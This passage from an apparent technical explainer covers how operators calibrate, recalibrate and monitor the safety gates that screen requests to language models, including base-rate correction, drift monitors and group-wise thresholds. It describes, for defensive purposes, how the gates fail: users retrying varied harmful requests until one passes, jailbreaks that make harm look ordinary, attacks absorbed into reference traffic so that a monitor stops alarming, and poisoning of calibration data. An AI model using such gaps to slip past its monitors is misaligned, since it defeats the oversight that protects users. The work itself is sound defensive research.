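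A change in traffic can also make a threshold too high. The probe flagged only 0.6% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from outside the study's data. An operator with similar traffic and a 5% limit on false positives could lower the thresholds and catch more misuse.

A threshold can fail even when a detector's ranking stays useful. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Typical scores for ordinary prompts differed between requests for mathematics, code and summaries, so a threshold set on one kind could be badly wrong for another. But the detector still ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one 87% of the time on summaries, the hardest kind. The paper recommends resetting the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each kind of prompt.

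### When the base rate changes

The simplest kind of change is in the base rate π, the share of requests that are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm for a request are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in that request:

p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) × Pr(request | harmful)/Pr(request | harmless).

If the base rate changes to π′ but harmful requests still look like earlier harmful ones and harmless requests like earlier harmless ones, the last ratio stays the same. The corrected score p′ then satisfies

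p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose a guard's scores are calibrated on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, but only one in 1,000 is harmful on the live service. A benchmark score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.001/0.999 gives about 0.009, which is also roughly the corrected score. With a threshold of τ = 0.01, the gate should let this request through. The operator could get the same decisions by keeping the original scores and raising the threshold to about 0.91.

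The operator also needs to know π′. If the gate flags a share d of harmful requests and a share a of harmless ones, it flags a share f = dπ′ + a(1 − π′) of all requests. It follows that

π′ = (f − a)/(d − a).

When harm is rare, a small change in a can cause a large error in this estimate. With d = 80%, a = 1% and a true base rate of 0.1%, the gate flags 1.08% of requests. If a rises to 1.1% without the operator noticing, the gate flags 1.18%, and the formula gives a base rate of 0.23%, more than twice the true one. A random audit with reliable labels avoids this problem.

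A conformal false-alarm limit needs no correction for a new base rate, because it depends only on harmless cases. Neither method automatically adjusts for a change in what harmful requests look like. If the share of harmful requests rises because a new jailbreak makes them look ordinary, the base-rate formula raises the odds of harm by the same factor for every request, although only some requests have become riskier.

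### Users who adapt

Guarantees based on past traffic are averages, and they don't cover inputs someone chose because they score low. If a gate misses 5% of harmful requests and a user tries 20 independent versions of one, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who learns from each result may need fewer. Even without deliberate evasion, the requests that matter most can be the hardest to catch. Karne found that monitors caught fewer of the requests that the main model would answer.

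An average over attempts can look much better than the results for each attacker goal. Alfano and colleagues had records of 15,507 attacks on their model, covering 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attacks had succeeded. When the researchers replayed the successful ones with the probe, only 0.56% of all the attacks still succeeded without being flagged, but these included at least one attack for 16 of the 88 behaviours. The attackers had no feedback from the probe, so these figures don't show how it would perform against people who adapt to it.

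A limit on false alarms holds up better under this kind of attack than a limit on misses. Bista and colleagues point out that changing harmful inputs affects how many of them the gate catches but not how often it flags harmless ones. An attacker who could add examples to the calibration set would threaten the false-alarm limit too.

New kinds of harm cause a similar problem even when no one is studying the gate. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) therefore model only safe text and flag inputs whose internal activations look unusual. Across six models, their two methods ranked unsafe inputs above safe ones 76% to 94% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% for a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. Their approach doesn't depend on a list of known harms, but a harmful request in ordinary wording may not look unusual.

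### Recalibrating on recent traffic

Recent traffic is a natural source of new calibration cases. When Tehabsim and colleagues used about 1,000 harmless prompts from real users to reset one detector's thresholds, its false-alarm rate on similar prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, the average share of jailbreaks it caught also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% figure had depended on a threshold that flagged more than a fifth of real users' harmless prompts.

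A small change in the new threshold could also greatly change how many attacks the detector catches. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama 2, it caught 11% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. An operator who recalibrates should therefore check each important kind of attack at the new threshold and consider whether catching more attacks would justify a slightly higher false-alarm limit.

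The new calibration cases must include harmless requests that the old gate flagged. The harmless requests it let through all scored below the old threshold, so a conformal threshold based on them alone would be lower. If the operator recalibrated this way at each update, the threshold would keep falling and false alarms would keep rising.

When harm is rare, an operator could avoid labeling by treating all recent traffic as harmless and setting a threshold that flags 1% of it. This keeps false alarms to roughly 1% or less. But if harmful requests rose to 1% of traffic and had the highest scores, they would account for every flag, and any further increase would raise the threshold and let some of them through. The operator should label at least the highest-scoring cases before calibrating on them.

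### Monitoring for drift

A drift monitor can warn the operator that recalibration is due. The one in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) needs no labels because it only compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set. It calculates the share of cases below each score in both sets, and raises an alarm if the two shares differ too much at any score.

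Across four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor correctly raised an alarm in 86.8% of runs. Most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with mainly harmful ones, so subtler changes would be harder to detect. On mixed production traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic, so a drift monitor, like the gate itself, depends on calibration data that resembles live traffic.

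After an alarm, Leong tried to adapt the classifiers without new labels by giving more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new traffic. This failed for three of the four classifiers. The model that estimated the weights separated old text from new perfectly, so it gave every calibration case the same minimum weight. Compressing the text representations to 32 numbers helped two of the classifiers with changes over time, but Leong did not measure whether it helped with the other kinds of change.

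In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) monitor a guard model's estimated errors instead of its scores. A probe estimates the probability that each verdict is wrong. Their method raises an alarm if doubtful verdicts become more common than in normal traffic.

One test simulated drift by gradually adding a new category of harm to recorded traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs with drift, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift. By the time of a typical alarm, about 420 items from the new category had arrived, and the category made up 11.5% of incoming items. A severe harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests might never set off such a monitor, so the operator would still need random audits.

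In a second experiment, Sandoval and Topcu responded to each alarm by labelling new cases and refitting the probe. The refitted probe can then reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. This restored performance to roughly its earlier level in 79 of 100 episodes, and the median number of labels used was 600. They also tried sequences of different attacks. After each repair, they added the attack to the reference traffic, which the monitor treats as normal. In two of five sequences, a later attack raised no alarm because so much of the reference traffic already consisted of attacks.

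### Preparing for a different mix

If the operator can foresee which groups might grow, multicalibration offers protection in advance. Suppose a score is calibrated within every group, and only the groups' shares of traffic change. Among new traffic with score v, the rate of harm is a weighted average of the groups' rates at that score. Each group's rate is v, so the average is also v, whatever the weights.

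Ordinary calibration doesn't have this property. The earlier two-language gate scored every request 0.008, which was correct overall while each language made up half the traffic. If language A grows to 90% of requests, the overall rate of harm rises to 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0136, which is above τ = 0.01. Letting everything through is then no longer the best decision, even for a gate that can't distinguish the languages. Separate scores of 0.015 for language A and 0.001 for the other language would still be correct.

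False-alarm limits work the same way. If a separate conformal threshold for each group limits its false alarms to 1%, the overall rate also stays within 1% for any mix of those groups. In Alfano and colleagues' study, a separate threshold for each source would have kept the operator's overall false-alarm rate within its limit even if the mix of sources changed, provided there were enough harmless sessions from each source to set its threshold.

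The score must be well calibrated within groups that are small today. If a group grows from 1% of traffic to 20%, its contribution to the overall error becomes 20 times as large. An operator who plans to launch in a new country should collect extra labels from that country's users beforehand, for example in a limited trial.

None of this helps if behaviour within a group changes, or if new traffic comes from a group the operator did not include. Until the operator has labels for a new group, it can send a larger share of that group's cases to reviewers, who can catch some of the gate's mistakes and supply the labels needed for calibration.
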